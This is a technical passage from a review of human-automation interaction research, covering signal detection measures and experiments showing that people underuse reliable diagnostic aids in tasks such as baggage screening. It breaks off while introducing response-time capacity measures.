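The claim that an aid helps more on a hard task is itself an interaction, between having an aid and the difficulty of the task. Whether it holds can depend on the units. Here is the fixed-shift screener with the 93% aid again:

| Benefit of the aid | Easy task (unaided d′ of 2) | Hard task (unaided d′ of 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in d′ | 0.93 | 1.02 |
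| Increase in percent correct | 8.7 points | 15.3 points |
| Share of errors removed | 55% | 49% |

The aid improves d′ by about the same amount on both tasks. It raises percent correct nearly twice as much on the hard task, but it removes a larger share of errors on the easy one. These results are all correct, and they differ because they measure the aid's benefit in different ways.

Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, raised this problem for experiments that measure the probability of a response. He argued that such probabilities are interesting only for what researchers can learn from them about some underlying quantity, so a researcher must specify how the two are related before interpreting an interaction. Sensitivity is one attempt to specify this relationship, but it depends on the assumption of two equally wide normal curves. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues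 (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, call an interaction removable if it disappears when the results are converted to some other scale that keeps them in the same order. They warn that such interactions do not allow unambiguous conclusions about psychological processes.

The sign of an interaction can also change with the scale. Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, simulated a company whose mentoring programme lowered the share of people quitting from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote workers and from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site workers. On-site workers benefited more in percentage points (13.9 against 3.4), but remote workers benefited more in relative risk (a 76% reduction against 30%). They advise researchers to state their scaling assumptions and show the results on every scale that could be justified. One scale may suit the decision at stake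 better than the others. An airport that wants to know how many more knives it will find needs counts, while a psychologist who wants to know how people weigh evidence has better reasons to use d′.

An interaction survives every such change of scale if the lines in a graph cross. The lines would cross here if people on the hard task did worse than people on the easy task without the aid but better with it, which seems unlikely. Smaller interactions may disappear when the scale changes. According to *Buy three but get only two*, the smallest of the three effects in a two-by-two experiment is always uninterpretable, because two effects that add up can look like an interaction on a distorted scale. In the d′ row above, the interaction is by far the smallest effect.

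When the unaided d′ is the same, a more reliable aid produces a larger gain on any scale that ranks better performance higher. For example, from a d′ of 2, the screener reaches 2.60 with the 85% aid and 3.07 with the 96% aid. The claim about how difficulty affects gain depends on the scale because it compares gains from different starting points.

Shortfalls also cover different parts of the scale. The screener's shortfall runs from a d′ of 2.60 to 2.64 with the 85% aid and from 3.07 to 3.66 with the 96% aid. In this case, the shortfall with the 96% aid is also larger in percent correct, at 2.9 points compared with 0.3. The two shortfalls would be equal only on a scale that stretched the lower range about fifteen times as much as the upper one, and it is hard to think of a reason to use such a scale.

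### Noise, ceilings and mixed cutoffs

An analyst calculates the optimum from each person's measured unaided d′, which is noisy, so the optimum is noisy too. With 50 signal and 50 noise trials, the standard error for someone with a true d′ of 2 is about 0.3. Suppose this person reaches an aided d′ of 2.93 with the 93% aid. If their unaided d′ is measured, by chance, as 1.7, the optimum is 3.10 and the ratio of aided to optimal d′ is 94%. If it is measured as 2.3, the optimum is 3.39 and the ratio is 86%. The share of the available gain falls much further, from 88% to 57%.

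These errors largely cancel in group averages, but they bias results more when an analyst sorts individuals by measured ability. People who score low by chance without the aid will appear both to find the task hard and to gain a lot from the aid, because the same error lowers their unaided d′ and inflates their gain. Randomly assigning people to easier and harder tasks avoids this bias, as long as the analyst compares whole groups. Excluding people for low scores reintroduces some of it. Bartlett and McCarley excluded participants with an unaided d′ below 0.5, although including them didn't change the pattern of results.

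At the top of the scale, the usual correction for perfect scores, which adds 0.5 to the counts, limits measured d′ to 4.67 with 50 signal and 50 noise trials. The limit is 4.14 with 25 of each and 5.16 with 100 of each. The correction also lowers scores that are already below the limit. A screener with a d′ of 2 who used the 96% aid perfectly would have a true aided d′ of 3.66 but would average about 3.6 over many such sessions. For a screener with a d′ of 3, the true value would be 4.18 and the average about 4.0.

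The correction makes perfect use of a very good aid look slightly imperfect, which exaggerates the finding that efficiency falls as reliability rises. The distortion is too small to explain shortfalls of half a d′ unit. It is also unlikely to explain the greater shortfall on the hardest task in *Leaving money on the table*, because it lowers measured efficiency most on easy tasks, where people score near the ceiling.

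Aided d′ also describes the operator and the aid together, because it pools trials with different cutoffs, as the formulas in *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* do. A screener with a d′ of 2 who uses the 93% aid perfectly has a pooled d′ of 3.23. An analyst who computed d′ separately for bags labelled "knife" and bags labelled "no knife" would get 2 for each group and might wrongly conclude that the aid had not helped.

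Pooling also lets bias affect the score. If the same screener raises both cutoffs by 1, perhaps to avoid holding up the queue, the pooled d′ drops from 3.23 to 3.13, even though the screener's eyesight is unchanged and the distance between the cutoffs is still optimal. An analyst could wrongly attribute the drop to underuse of the aid.

### Modelling people and groups together

Hierarchical models deal with several of these problems at once. Bartlett and McCarley used one when they compared possible strategies. At its top level, the model assumes that d′ values and cutoffs are normally distributed across the population. It draws each participant's values from those distributions and converts them into hit and false alarm rates, which predict the participant's raw counts.

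Such a model needs no correction for perfect scores because it works with the counts. Someone with 50 hits out of 50 gets a high but finite d′, determined partly by the rest of the group's data. The model also moves noisy scores towards the group average. If true d′ values have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and each measurement has a standard error of 0.3, the best estimate for a person who scored 3 is about 2.7. The analyst can recalculate the optimum for every sample from the chains, so the HDI for the shortfall includes the uncertainty about unaided d′. The model can also estimate separate cutoffs for trials after the aid's "signal" and "no signal" judgements, so the analyst doesn't have to infer them from a pooled d′.

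Pulling estimates towards the average this way is reliable only if the model describes the group correctly. If half the participants ignore the aid and the other half copy it, a model with a single bell curve of cutoffs will describe a typical operator unlike any of them. The model also can't estimate d′ precisely for someone who makes no errors. A perfect score fits a d′ of 6 and a d′ of 8 almost equally well, so the estimate comes mostly from the group.

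The models that Bartlett and McCarley compared also assumed that participants saw equally well with and without the aid. Testing this assumption requires other evidence, such as response times or records of where people look, because running more chains or drawing more samples can't show whether it is true.

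## Laboratory experiments with one highly reliable aid

In the three experiments Bartlett and McCarley published in 2017, participants played geologists who sorted samples of a fictional mineral, Vibranium, into an orange strain and a blue strain. Each sample was an image of 256 by 256 pixels. In an orange sample, each pixel had a 52% chance of being orange and a 48% chance of being blue, and in a blue sample the chances were reversed. A program that counted the pixels would almost never make a mistake, but people can't count 65,536 pixels by eye, and participants working alone were right about 84% of the time.

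The instructions gave participants the aid's reliability (93%) and described the aid as a test of the sample's chemistry, so participants had reason to believe it used information they couldn't see. They were always free to disagree with it.

On an aided trial, the aid's judgment, for example "Aid judges: Orange 2.14", appeared for one second. The image then stayed on the screen until the participant chose a colour, after which a message showed whether the choice was correct. Unaided trials were the same, except that "Waiting for sample" replaced the aid's judgment. Participants practised for 50 trials without the aid and 50 with it. They then did 100 test trials of each kind, and the order of the two blocks varied between participants.

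The number after the colour indicated how strong the aid's evidence was. The second experiment displayed only the colour. The third restored the number and added a score that rose by 5 points for every correct answer and fell by 5 for every error. The table gives the gain and the shortfall from the optimal contingent cutoff strategy, both in d′ units, with 95% HDIs in brackets.

| Experiment | Participants | Aid's display | Gain | Shortfall |
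|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | Colour and rating | 0.48 (0.20 to 0.75) | 0.75 (0.54 to 0.96) |
| 2 | 37 | Colour only | 0.55 (0.35 to 0.76) | 0.65 (0.47 to 0.82) |
| 3 | 36 | Colour and rating, plus points | 0.58 (0.33 to 0.83) | 0.66 (0.44 to 0.87) |
| All three | 113 | | 0.54 (0.40 to 0.67) | 0.69 (0.57 to 0.80) |

The analyses excluded four people from the first experiment and one from the second because their unaided scores were low. Across the three experiments, the average gain was about 44% of what the best pair of cutoffs would have produced.

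### Seven benchmark strategies

People used the aid badly, as the shortfall of 0.69 shows. To find out what they did with it, Bartlett and McCarley calculated the aided d′ that each participant would have reached under seven strategies. Two of these, optimal weighting of graded evidence and the optimal contingent cutoff strategy, are the limits worked out earlier, and the other five are simpler.

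Uniform weighting is the equal-weights rule for graded evidence from the earlier calculations.

Under the no/no strategy, the operator answers "no signal" only if neither the operator nor the aid detects one. At the airport, the screener would pull aside every bag that either the screener or the aid flagged. Under the best decides strategy, whichever of the two has the higher d′ makes all the decisions. Most participants were less sensitive than this aid, so for them the strategy amounts to copying the aid.

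Coin flip and probability matching both concern disagreements. The operator judges the case alone, keeps that answer if the aid agrees, and otherwise follows the aid with a fixed probability r:

aided hit rate = r × aid's hit rate + (1 − r) × operator's hit rate

The same equation gives the false alarm rate. The value of r is 0.5 in the coin flip strategy and equals the aid's reliability, here 0.93, in probability matching. Probability matching is named after a habit people show in guessing games. If a red light comes on 70% of the time and a green one 30%, many people guess red on about 70% of trials, although always guessing red would win more often. The coin flip and probability matching strategies both waste information because the operator is as likely to overrule the aid on a murky image as on a clear one.

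The next table ranks the seven strategies by the d′ they would give a screener who has an unaided d′ of 2 and uses the 93% aid. The last column gives the average difference between predicted and observed d′ in the combined data from the three experiments. A positive number means participants did worse than the strategy predicts.

| Strategy | Aided d′ for the screener | Predicted minus observed d′ (95% HDI) |
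|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | 3.57 | 1.00 (0.89 to 1.12) |
| Uniform weighting | 3.50 | 0.92 (0.80 to 1.03) |
| Optimal contingent cutoffs | 3.23 | 0.69 (0.57 to 0.80) |
| No/no | 3.07 | 0.46 (0.34 to 0.57) |
| Best decides | 2.95 | 0.29 (0.17 to 0.41) |
| Probability matching | 2.86 | 0.11 (−0.01 to 0.22) |
| Coin flip | 2.41 | −0.27 (−0.38 to −0.16) |

The ranking holds for d′ but not for accuracy. A screener who followed the no/no strategy would find 99% of the knives but would also flag 22% of the harmless bags. If half the bags hold knives, the screener would be correct 89% of the time, the same as with the coin flip strategy and worse than the aid alone. No/no ranks fourth because d′ does not count the strategy's strong bias towards answering "signal".

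### Worse than copying the aid

Participants' sensitivity was closest to the level predicted by probability matching, the second least efficient strategy on the list. In each experiment taken separately, the observed d′ didn't differ credibly from that prediction.

Aided participants performed worse than best decides predicts. They made about 10 errors per 100 images, compared with about 16 on their own and 7 for the aid alone. The average participant would therefore have done better by always following the aid's suggestion without looking at the image.

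This is strong evidence that people can badly underuse a good aid even in favourable conditions. Participants knew how reliable the aid was, and they found out after every trial whether they had been right to follow it. They are therefore unlikely to have underused it because they did not know its accuracy, though 150 aided trials, including practice, may be too few for people to learn how much better an aid is than they are.

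These experiments don't show how difficulty or reliability affects people's use of an aid, because everyone sorted equally speckled images with the same 93% reliable aid. Some participants were better than others at sorting the images by eye, but comparing them would be subject to the measurement errors described earlier.

The participants were also university students, with an average age of 21 or 22, who took part in a session of about 45 minutes. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* replicated the inefficiency with more realistic images, but security officers who have worked with one machine for years may have learned to trust it more or less than the students did, and the 2017 data are not enough to determine which.

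### Cutoffs that fit none of the strategies

Participants were roughly as sensitive as probability matching predicts, but their cutoffs show that they were not using that strategy. Matching probabilities would have meant following the aid in nearly every disagreement, which would have moved their cutoffs a long way after each label. Their cutoffs moved in the right direction, but after either label they were more than 1.3 units closer to neutral than probability matching predicts. They were about 0.2 units closer than even the coin flip strategy predicts.

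Bartlett and McCarley then fitted four models to the raw counts of hits and false alarms. They scored each with the deviance information criterion (DIC), which rewards a close fit and penalizes complexity. Lower scores are better, and a difference of 3 to 7 points counts as considerable evidence for the lower-scoring model. The no/no model scored 4,120 and the best decides model scored 2,652. A contingent cutoff model whose cutoffs could take any value scored 2,375. It effectively tied with a deferral model, in which each person followed the aid in some fixed share of their disagreements with it, which scored 2,374.

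The two leading models differ on when participants follow the aid. In the contingent cutoff model, participants overrule the aid when the image looks clear to them. In the deferral model, the clarity of the image does not affect whether they defer, and in the best fit, participants were spread evenly from those who never deferred to the aid to those who always did.

Bartlett and McCarley prefer the contingent cutoff model because they find it implausible that people would have no common tendency. The fitted cutoffs averaged −0.54 after "signal" and 0.60 after "no signal", while the best values were −1.19 and 1.19, so on average people moved their cutoffs about half as far as they should have. The intervals around these averages exclude the best values, but this doesn't show that participants were unanimously too cautious about following the aid, as Bartlett and McCarley conclude. An interval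 around an average gets narrower as more people take part, however much they differ from one another, so a few participants could have copied the aid outright and the interval could still exclude the best values.

The contingent cutoff account also doesn't fully explain the participants' shortfall. The screener who always moved the cutoff by 0.647, half the best shift, fell only 0.30 short of the optimum. Participants shifted by a similar amount on average but fell more than twice as far short. Differences between people could explain part of this, because those who barely shift lose more than those near the best shift gain. Cutoffs that vary from trial to trial would also lower d′. Participants may also have looked less carefully at the images after seeing the aid's answer. The published analyses don't separate these possibilities.

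### Ratings that brought no credible benefit

The aid's ratings in the first and third experiments were very informative. Because of how the program generated the aid's evidence, the odds that its answer is right are e raised to three times the rating. "Orange 2.14" therefore means odds of about 600 to 1 that the sample is orange, while "Orange 0.20" means less than 2 to 1. A sensible participant would follow the first almost regardless of how the image looked and give the second very little weight.

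Participants knew only that a higher rating meant the aid was more likely to be right. They could still have followed a simple rule, such as deferring to the aid when its rating was high and trusting their own eyes when it was low. But the gain was slightly larger in the second experiment, which had no ratings, than in the first, by 0.07 (95% HDI −0.27 to 0.41).

Bartlett and McCarley suggest that participants disregarded the ratings entirely, perhaps to avoid the effort of remembering a number. The data are also consistent with participants making some use of the ratings. Perfect use of the ratings would have raised d′ by only about 0.3 over perfect use of the labels alone, and the interval includes a benefit of up to 0.27. The data do rule out anything close to good use of the ratings, because participants fell about a full d′ unit short of optimal weighting.

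Participants probably didn't fall short of the optimum because they had trouble finding the right weights. Uniform weighting would have brought them within about 0.1 of it, and doesn't require knowing whether the person or the aid is more accurate. Bartlett and McCarley later found, in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, that presenting the aid's evidence in other ways didn't help either.

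The points in the third experiment made no clear difference either. The gain was 0.10 larger than in the first experiment, with an interval from −0.27 to 0.47. Everyone received the same 10 Australian dollars, so this was a weak test of incentives.

### Pairs of people do better

McCarley (2020), in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, reports that teams of a person and an aid with a d′ of 3 were substantially less efficient than pairs of human collaborators. This suggests that the inefficiency is not simply due to people being bad at combining their own judgment with anyone else's.

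Research on human pairs, the source of the coin flip strategy, suggests how well people can perform together. In an experiment described in *The role of metacognition in human social interactions*, two people each judged which of two brief displays contained an odd striped patch, and talked it over when they disagreed. Their joint decisions were better than those of the better partner alone. According to *On the combination of two visual cognition systems using combinatorial fusion*, weighted confidence sharing, in which partners tell each other how sure they are, was the only one of four models that fit such pairs. The coin flip model did not fit them. Weighted confidence sharing predicts the same sensitivity for a pair as uniform weighting does.

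In *Collaborative Visual Search*, Enright (2019) tested pairs on a task closer to real screening. Across four experiments, 60 pairs searched X-ray images of bags for knives. Average sensitivity was 1.49 for people working alone and 1.85 for pairs, a gain of 0.36 (95% interval 0.25 to 0.47). Uniform weighting would have produced 2.10 if the partners' errors had been independent, but both partners tended to miss the same well-hidden knives. Averaging their separate confidence ratings would have produced only 1.65, less than the pairs' 1.85.

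Enright's pairs achieved 59% of the gain available under uniform weighting with independent errors, and the participants who sorted Vibranium achieved 37%. The pairs' true efficiency was probably higher, because their errors were correlated and so they could not have reached that benchmark.

This comparison can't show whether people discount advice because it comes from a machine, however, because the two kinds of team faced different problems. Two students are usually about equally good at finding knives, so treating each other as equals is close to ideal. The aid was better than most of its users, so they had to defer to it far more often than they would to a peer. Human partners can also gather more evidence together than either would alone, by pointing to a suspicious shape or dividing the image between them, whereas the aid only offered one line of text before the image appeared. Testing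 whether the source of advice matters would require giving participants identical advice and telling some of them that it came from a person.

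## Experiments that vary aid reliability and task difficulty

In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, published online in August 2020, Bartlett and McCarley varied the reliability of the aid in the orange-or-blue sorting task from their 2017 experiments. Participants judged the images alone or with an aid that was right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. The 85% and 96% aids made people better at telling the two colours apart, but the 60% aid didn't. Yet people came close to optimal performance with the 60% aid and fell far short of it with the 96% aid.

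This supports two parts of the general claim, that gain rises and efficiency falls as reliability increases. The evidence on gain is strongest for the large difference in reliability between the 60% aid and the other two, because *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* reports how each of the better aids compares with the 60% aid. It is less certain how much more people gained from the 96% aid than from the 85% aid.

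### Why near-optimal use of a 60% aid is no achievement

A screener with an unaided d′ of 2 can gain at most 0.04 from an aid that is 60% reliable, so using the aid optimally is almost the same as working alone. Suppose one such screener ignores the aid, a second flips a coin whenever the aid disagrees with them, and a third always copies the aid. The table gives each screener's efficiency, which is their aided d′ divided by the optimal aided d′.

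| Habit | 60% aid | 85% aid | 96% aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the aid | 98% | 76% | 55% |
| Flips a coin when they disagree | 57% | 77% | 70% |
| Copies the aid | 25% | 79% | 96% |

Of the three habits, ignoring the aid is the most efficient with the 60% aid and the least efficient with the 96% aid. People who ignore a weak aid can therefore come close to the optimum without any skill in using it.

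A gain of 0.04 is also too small for an experiment of ordinary size to detect. If each person did 100 trials alone and 100 with the aid, the experiment would need more than 800 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain, even if they all used the aid perfectly. So we should expect to see no improvement with the 60% aid whether people used it perfectly or ignored it.

Bartlett and McCarley's participants evidently did not follow a bad aid blindly. Copying the 60% aid would have cut a screener's d′ from 2 to about 0.5, and settling disagreements with the aid by coin flip would have cut it to about 1.2. People who performed near the optimum can't have suffered losses that large.

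With the 85% aid, all three habits give almost the same efficiency. This screener is right 84% of the time alone, about as often as the aid, so it makes little difference which of them decides. An aided d′ of about 2 could come from someone who ignores such an aid completely or from someone who always follows it. Overall sensitivity can show whether people give an aid enough weight only if the aid is clearly better than they are.

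Participants didn't depend on the 96% aid much more than on the 60% one. Their lower efficiency with the 96% aid doesn't mean they distrusted it more, because in the fixed-shift calculation, a screener who adjusts by the same modest amount for every aid is also less efficient with the 96% aid.

### Making the task harder as well

*Ironic efficiency* varied only the aid, while *Leaving money on the table* (Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett, Wickens and McCarley; online November 2025, in print June 2026) also varied the difficulty of the task. Its 127 participants, tested in 2023, each worked both with and without an aid. Each participant had only one level of difficulty and one level of aid reliability, so nobody could carry habits over from one level to another.

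As the team predicted, people used an aid less efficiently when the aid was more reliable or the task was harder. The team concluded that people underuse aids because they don't increase their dependence enough when the aid gets better or the task gets harder. That explanation fits the fixed-shift calculation, but it would also hold if people responded more strongly to a better aid, though not strongly enough.

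The abstract gives the direction of these differences but not the reliability levels, group averages or gains, and it doesn't mention an interaction. It describes the loss of accuracy as substantial. The 2017 experiments give some idea of how large such a loss might be. Participants gained 0.54 from an aid that was 93% reliable. A screener with an unaided d′ of 2 could gain as much by perfectly using an aid that was only 83% reliable. In effect, underuse wasted about 10 percentage points of the aid's reliability.

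The shortfall on the hardest task is especially informative when the aid is very good, because the right strategy is then simple. With a 96% reliable aid, an operator whose own d′ is 1 can reach a d′ of 3.50 just by copying the aid. An operator who does badly in that situation has overruled the aid too often, rather than failed at a hard calculation.

### Whether difficulty and reliability compound each other

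The direction of any interaction between difficulty and reliability would give some evidence about how people use aids. The next table compares the operator who always shifts the cutoff by 0.647 with the operator who always makes half of the best shift. Unaided d′ is 2 in the easy task and 1 in the hard task. The table shows calculations, and neither its levels nor its results come from an experiment.

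| Task and aid | Possible gain | Gain with the fixed shift | Shortfall with the fixed shift | Shortfall with half the best shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, 85% | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Easy, 96% | 1.66 | 1.07 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Hard, 85% | 1.12 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Hard, 96% | 2.50 | 1.13 | 1.37 | 0.25 |

For the operator with the fixed shift, going from the 85% aid to the 96% aid increases the shortfall by 0.55 on the easy task and by 1.00 on the hard one, so reliability has a larger effect when the task is hard. For the operator who makes half the best shift, the same change increases the shortfall by 0.25 on the easy task and by only 0.04 on the hard one, so the interaction has the opposite sign.

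That makes it a useful but demanding test. The width of the interval around the average shortfall in 2017 suggests that individual shortfalls had a standard deviation of about 0.6. If 127 people were divided equally among four groups, the standard error would be about 0.11 for the effect of difficulty or reliability and about 0.22 for their interaction. If the shift is fixed, the interaction should be 0.45, which is about two standard errors from zero. An experiment of this size could therefore detect the two main effects easily but leave the interaction uncertain. With more than four groups, the interaction would be even harder to estimate.

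Whether a better aid reduces efficiency more on the easy or the hard task also depends on how efficiency is measured. With the better aid, the fixed-shift operator's share of the available gain falls from 94% to 64% on the easy task and from 67% to 45% on the hard one, a larger drop on the easy task. For the same behaviour, the shortfall in d′ units grows more on the hard task.

Experiments directly support both the finding that efficiency falls as the aid becomes more reliable and the finding that it falls as the task becomes harder. Whether the two effects compound each other is still unknown.

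### Whether a harder task brings a larger gain

This part of the claim has the weakest direct evidence of the four. A harder task makes a larger gain possible, but the fixed-shift operator achieves very little of that extra gain. In the table, the harder task raises this operator's gain by 0.15 with the 85% aid and by 0.06 with the 96% aid. Individual gains varied enough in 2017 that a comparison between two halves of a 127-person sample would have a standard error of about 0.13. If people behave like this operator, an experiment of that size would probably fail to detect the increase.

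Someone who makes half of the best shift gains much more on the hard task than on the easy one (0.91 against 0.48 with the 85% aid, and 2.25 against 1.26 with the 96% aid). There is some tension within the general claim, because a fixed shift produces the steepest fall in efficiency on hard tasks but also the smallest rise in gain. Both can be true of the same people, but evidence of a very large rise in gain would count against the fixed shift.

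The same X-ray image is harder for a novice than for a professional, so comparing the two groups is another way to study the effect of task difficulty. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, certified screeners had an average d′ of 2.31, and novices had an average of 1.32. Novices with the aid did significantly better than novices without it (p = 0.003), while the aid made no detectable difference to the certified screeners' performance (p = 0.68).

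The gain looks larger for people who find the task harder, but the direct test of that difference gave a p-value of 0.060, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. A significant effect in one group and a non-significant one in another are not enough to show that the groups differ. A similar test on how well people located the target in the image gave clearer evidence of a difference, with a p-value of 0.009.

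Even if the difference is real, something other than unaided sensitivity may explain it. Certified screeners and novices also differed strongly in self-confidence, and confident professionals may give an aid less weight than nervous beginners do. An experiment that varied image difficulty between two initially similar groups would avoid this problem. The result is consistent with the claim about gain, but I think it makes the claim only slightly more plausible.

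### When hard cases are hard for the aid too

In the calculations so far, the task becomes harder for the person but the aid stays equally reliable. Experimenters can arrange this because they control the aid's reliability. Outside the laboratory, a dense bag or a blurred scan often makes the aid less reliable too.

If harder images lower the screener's d′ from 2 to 1 and the aid's reliability from 93% to 85%, the possible gain falls slightly, from 1.23 to 1.12, and the fixed-shift screener's gain falls from 0.93 to 0.75. This is the reverse of the claim that aids help most on hard tasks, although the aid is still much better than the person. Efficiency also falls, from 91% to 83% of the optimum. An airport that installs an aid because its screeners struggle with cluttered bags should therefore find out how reliable the aid is on those bags, since an average over all bags may hide the drop.

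*Transparent systems, opaque results* also describes two opposite ways people may react to difficulty. Operators who find a task hard may depend more on the aid, even accepting its answers when they could have done better alone. Wickens and Dixon compared this to clinging to a "concrete life preserver". But if the aid makes more errors on hard cases and operators notice them, they may trust it and depend on it less. Operators are especially likely to notice false alarms.

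Which reaction is stronger presumably depends on how visible the aid's errors are. A driver learns at once that a collision warning was false, but a screener who lets a knife through on the aid's advice may never find out. Participants in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, a study of response times, were more influenced by an aid on difficult tasks, which is some evidence for greater dependence. This doesn't contradict the finding that efficiency falls as tasks get harder. When the screener's d′ drops from 2 to 1, the optimal shift in cutoff doubles. A screener who increases the shift by only a third is more influenced by the aid than before, but further from the best use of it.

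### Do people depend more on better aids?

If people always underuse good aids, they may not notice an aid's quality at all. Some studies record how often people follow an aid, but this is a misleading measure of whether they notice its quality. The next table shows how often three screeners, all with an unaided d′ of 2, would agree with the aid's labels if half the bags held knives.

| Screener | 60% aid | 85% aid | 96% aid |
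|---|---|---|---|
| Never reads the label | 57% | 74% | 81% |
| Always shifts the cutoff by 0.647 | 71% | 86% | 93% |
| Uses the best cutoffs | 62% | 89% | 98% |

Agreement rises steeply even for the screener who never reads the label, because a good screener and a good aid are both usually right and so usually give the same answer. An experimenter who saw agreement climb from 57% to 81% might well conclude, wrongly, that this screener had learned to trust the better aid.

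The table also shows that the same fixed shift can lead a screener to rely too much on one aid and too little on another. The fixed-shift screener agrees with the 60% aid on 71% of bags, compared with 62% under the best strategy, and with the 96% aid on 93% of bags, compared with 98%. Because the 96% aid is wrong about only 4% of bags, a screener who overrules it on 7% must be discarding some correct answers.

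A better measure counts only the cases in which people follow an aid without checking it. Schuler (2024) pooled results on such blind responses from earlier studies in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, a University of Michigan dissertation. Schuler separated compliance, which means acting on an alarm, from reliance, which means accepting the absence of one. The positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are correct, and the negative predictive value is the share of non-alarms that are correct. Both are 93% for the unbiased 93% aid when half the bags hold knives.

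Blind compliance rose with the aid's positive predictive value (slope 0.74), and blind reliance rose with its negative predictive value (slope 0.89). People also checked less as the aid improved, with slopes of −0.52 after alarms and −0.90 after non-alarms. The evidence that these two slopes differ is weak (p = 0.08).

So people notice how good an aid is and act on it. This counts against the most literal version of the fixed shift, in which an operator treats a 60% aid and a 96% aid exactly alike. It is compatible with the weaker conclusion of *Leaving money on the table*, that people raise their dependence too little. Schuler's slopes can't be used to determine how much would have been enough, because the best amount of checking depends on how well the operator sees and how much time or effort checking takes.

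In Schuler's experiments, participants used an aid to look for threats in images while doing a separate tracking task. They gave up some accuracy on the images to pay more attention to the tracking, which may be sensible even though it would lower their score on a measure based on detection alone. In an experiment with 25 participants in each of five conditions, people used feedback from each trial to adjust to the aid, and their behaviour moved towards a theoretical optimum that took the option of checking into account. Schuler cautions that this optimum still needs empirical validation.

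The large shortfalls in Bartlett and McCarley's experiments come from people who used their own judgment when they should have accepted the aid's. They can't come mainly from people who didn't bother to look, because the screener who copied the 96% aid in the earlier table reached 96% of the optimum.

### The 70% threshold and why it should move

A designer may simply want to know how reliable an aid has to be to be worth having. In 2007, Wickens and Dixon pooled studies of imperfect diagnostic automation and found that aids below about 70% reliability tended not to help. This figure became a widely used rule of thumb. The results of *Ironic efficiency* are consistent with it, since the 60% aid brought no gain and the 85% aid did, but they would also fit any other threshold between 60% and 85%.

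A perfect user would have no such threshold. When half the cases are signals, an unbiased aid carries no information at 50% reliability, and any reliability above that can help a little. (An aid that was always wrong would be as useful as one that was always right if the operator knew to reverse it.) A weak aid makes people worse only because they give it too much weight, so the break-even point depends on participants' habits as well as on their aids.

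It also depends on how good those people are without help. For an operator who copies the aid, the break-even reliability is simply the operator's own accuracy. For one who shifts the cutoff by a fixed amount s in each direction, it is the reliability R at which the aided hit rate equals the unaided one:

R = [Φ(d′/2) − Φ(d′/2 − s)] / [Φ(d′/2 + s) − Φ(d′/2 − s)]

The numerator is what the operator loses when the aid is wrong, and the denominator is that loss plus what the operator gains when the aid is right. The table applies the formula with s = 0.647, again assuming that half of the cases are signals and that neither the operator nor the aid is biased.

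| Unaided d′ | Accuracy alone | Break-even with the fixed shift | Break-even when copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 54% | 60% |
| 1 | 69% | 58% | 69% |
| 2 | 84% | 65% | 84% |
| 3 | 93% | 72% | 93% |

The break-even point rises with ability because a correct label helps little when the operator would usually have been right anyway. For an operator with a d′ of 3, a wrong label lowers the chance of a correct answer by about 13 percentage points and a correct label raises it by only about 5, so the aid has to be right much more often than wrong to break even. For an operator with a d′ of 0.5, a wrong label lowers the chance by about 25 points and a correct one raises it by about 22, so the aid needs to be right only slightly more often than wrong.

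A mixture of studies with different tasks and different habits would be expected to average about 70%, but that average is a poor guide to any one study. Among operators with the fixed shift, an aid at the supposed 70% threshold would raise a d′ of 1 to 1.31 and a d′ of 2 to 2.13 but lower a d′ of 3 to 2.95, so it would help a trainee and slightly hinder a specialist.

Monfort's dissertation, *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task* (2017), gives empirical reasons to doubt a single reliability threshold. The 70% figure is an aggregate over a wide variety of studies, and Monfort wanted to know whether it held for soldiers who have to find and identify vehicles on a battlefield. It didn't hold consistently. The reliability an aid needed to help depended on whether its errors were misses or false alarms, whether the targets were near or far, and whether the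 soldier had to detect a vehicle or say which type it was.

Distance is the factor closest to task difficulty. Far vehicles are harder to see, so if the aid's reliability stays the same, the calculation predicts a lower break-even point for them than for near ones. Detection and identification also differ in how often guessing succeeds. Guessing whether a vehicle is present is right half the time if half the scenes contain one, while guessing among four equally common types is right only a quarter of the time. A 70% reliable aid is therefore much further above chance in identification than in detection, so the percentages can't be compared directly across the two tasks.

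The effect of error type is less settled. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* includes a simulated baggage screening study that varied whether a 95% reliable aid tended towards misses or false alarms. It found no evidence that false alarms hurt people's performance more than misses did. But an aid this reliable makes few errors of either kind, so error type could still matter near a break-even point, where errors are common.

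Monfort also found that the reliability threshold varied substantially with the outcome measured, so an aid that is 70% reliable, for example, could improve one aspect of performance but not another.

The same factors had less effect on how much people trusted the aid and how hard they felt they were working. Monfort suggests that people may not be aware of how an aid is changing their performance. If so, an organisation has to find its own break-even point by measuring how well operators do with and without the aid on the kind of cases they will face, rather than by asking them whether they like it.

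## Experiments that measure efficiency by response time

An aid can change how long a decision takes as well as how good it is. A screener who reads the label "knife" might spot the knife sooner, or might take longer because they stop to compare the label with the image. Response-time experiments measure whether an aid speeds or slows the processing of a case, and faster processing counts as more efficient. The experiments described so far defined efficiency by how much of the aid's information people use, which they measured by comparing people's d′ with the optimal d′. A slow, careful operator can be efficient by that definition but inefficient by response time.

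### The capacity coefficient

These experiments use Systems Factorial Technology, a set of methods for inferring from response times how people process several sources of information. According to *The perceptual processing of fused multi-spectral imagery*, the methods can show whether people process the sources together or one at a time, whether they finish with all of them before responding, and whether a second source slows the processing of the first.

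The measure of speed is the capacity coefficient. *Merging the Psychophysical Function With Response Times for Auditory Detection* gives a version for two signals, such as two tones, which compares responses to the pair with what two independent detectors working side by side would produce. Yamani and McCarley (2016), in *Workload Capacity*, adapted this approach to automated aids. Later studies switched to a version that needs no assumption about whether people wait for one source or both, because it compares operators with themselves working alone:

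C(t) = K_unaided(t) / K_aided(t), where K(t) = ln F(t)

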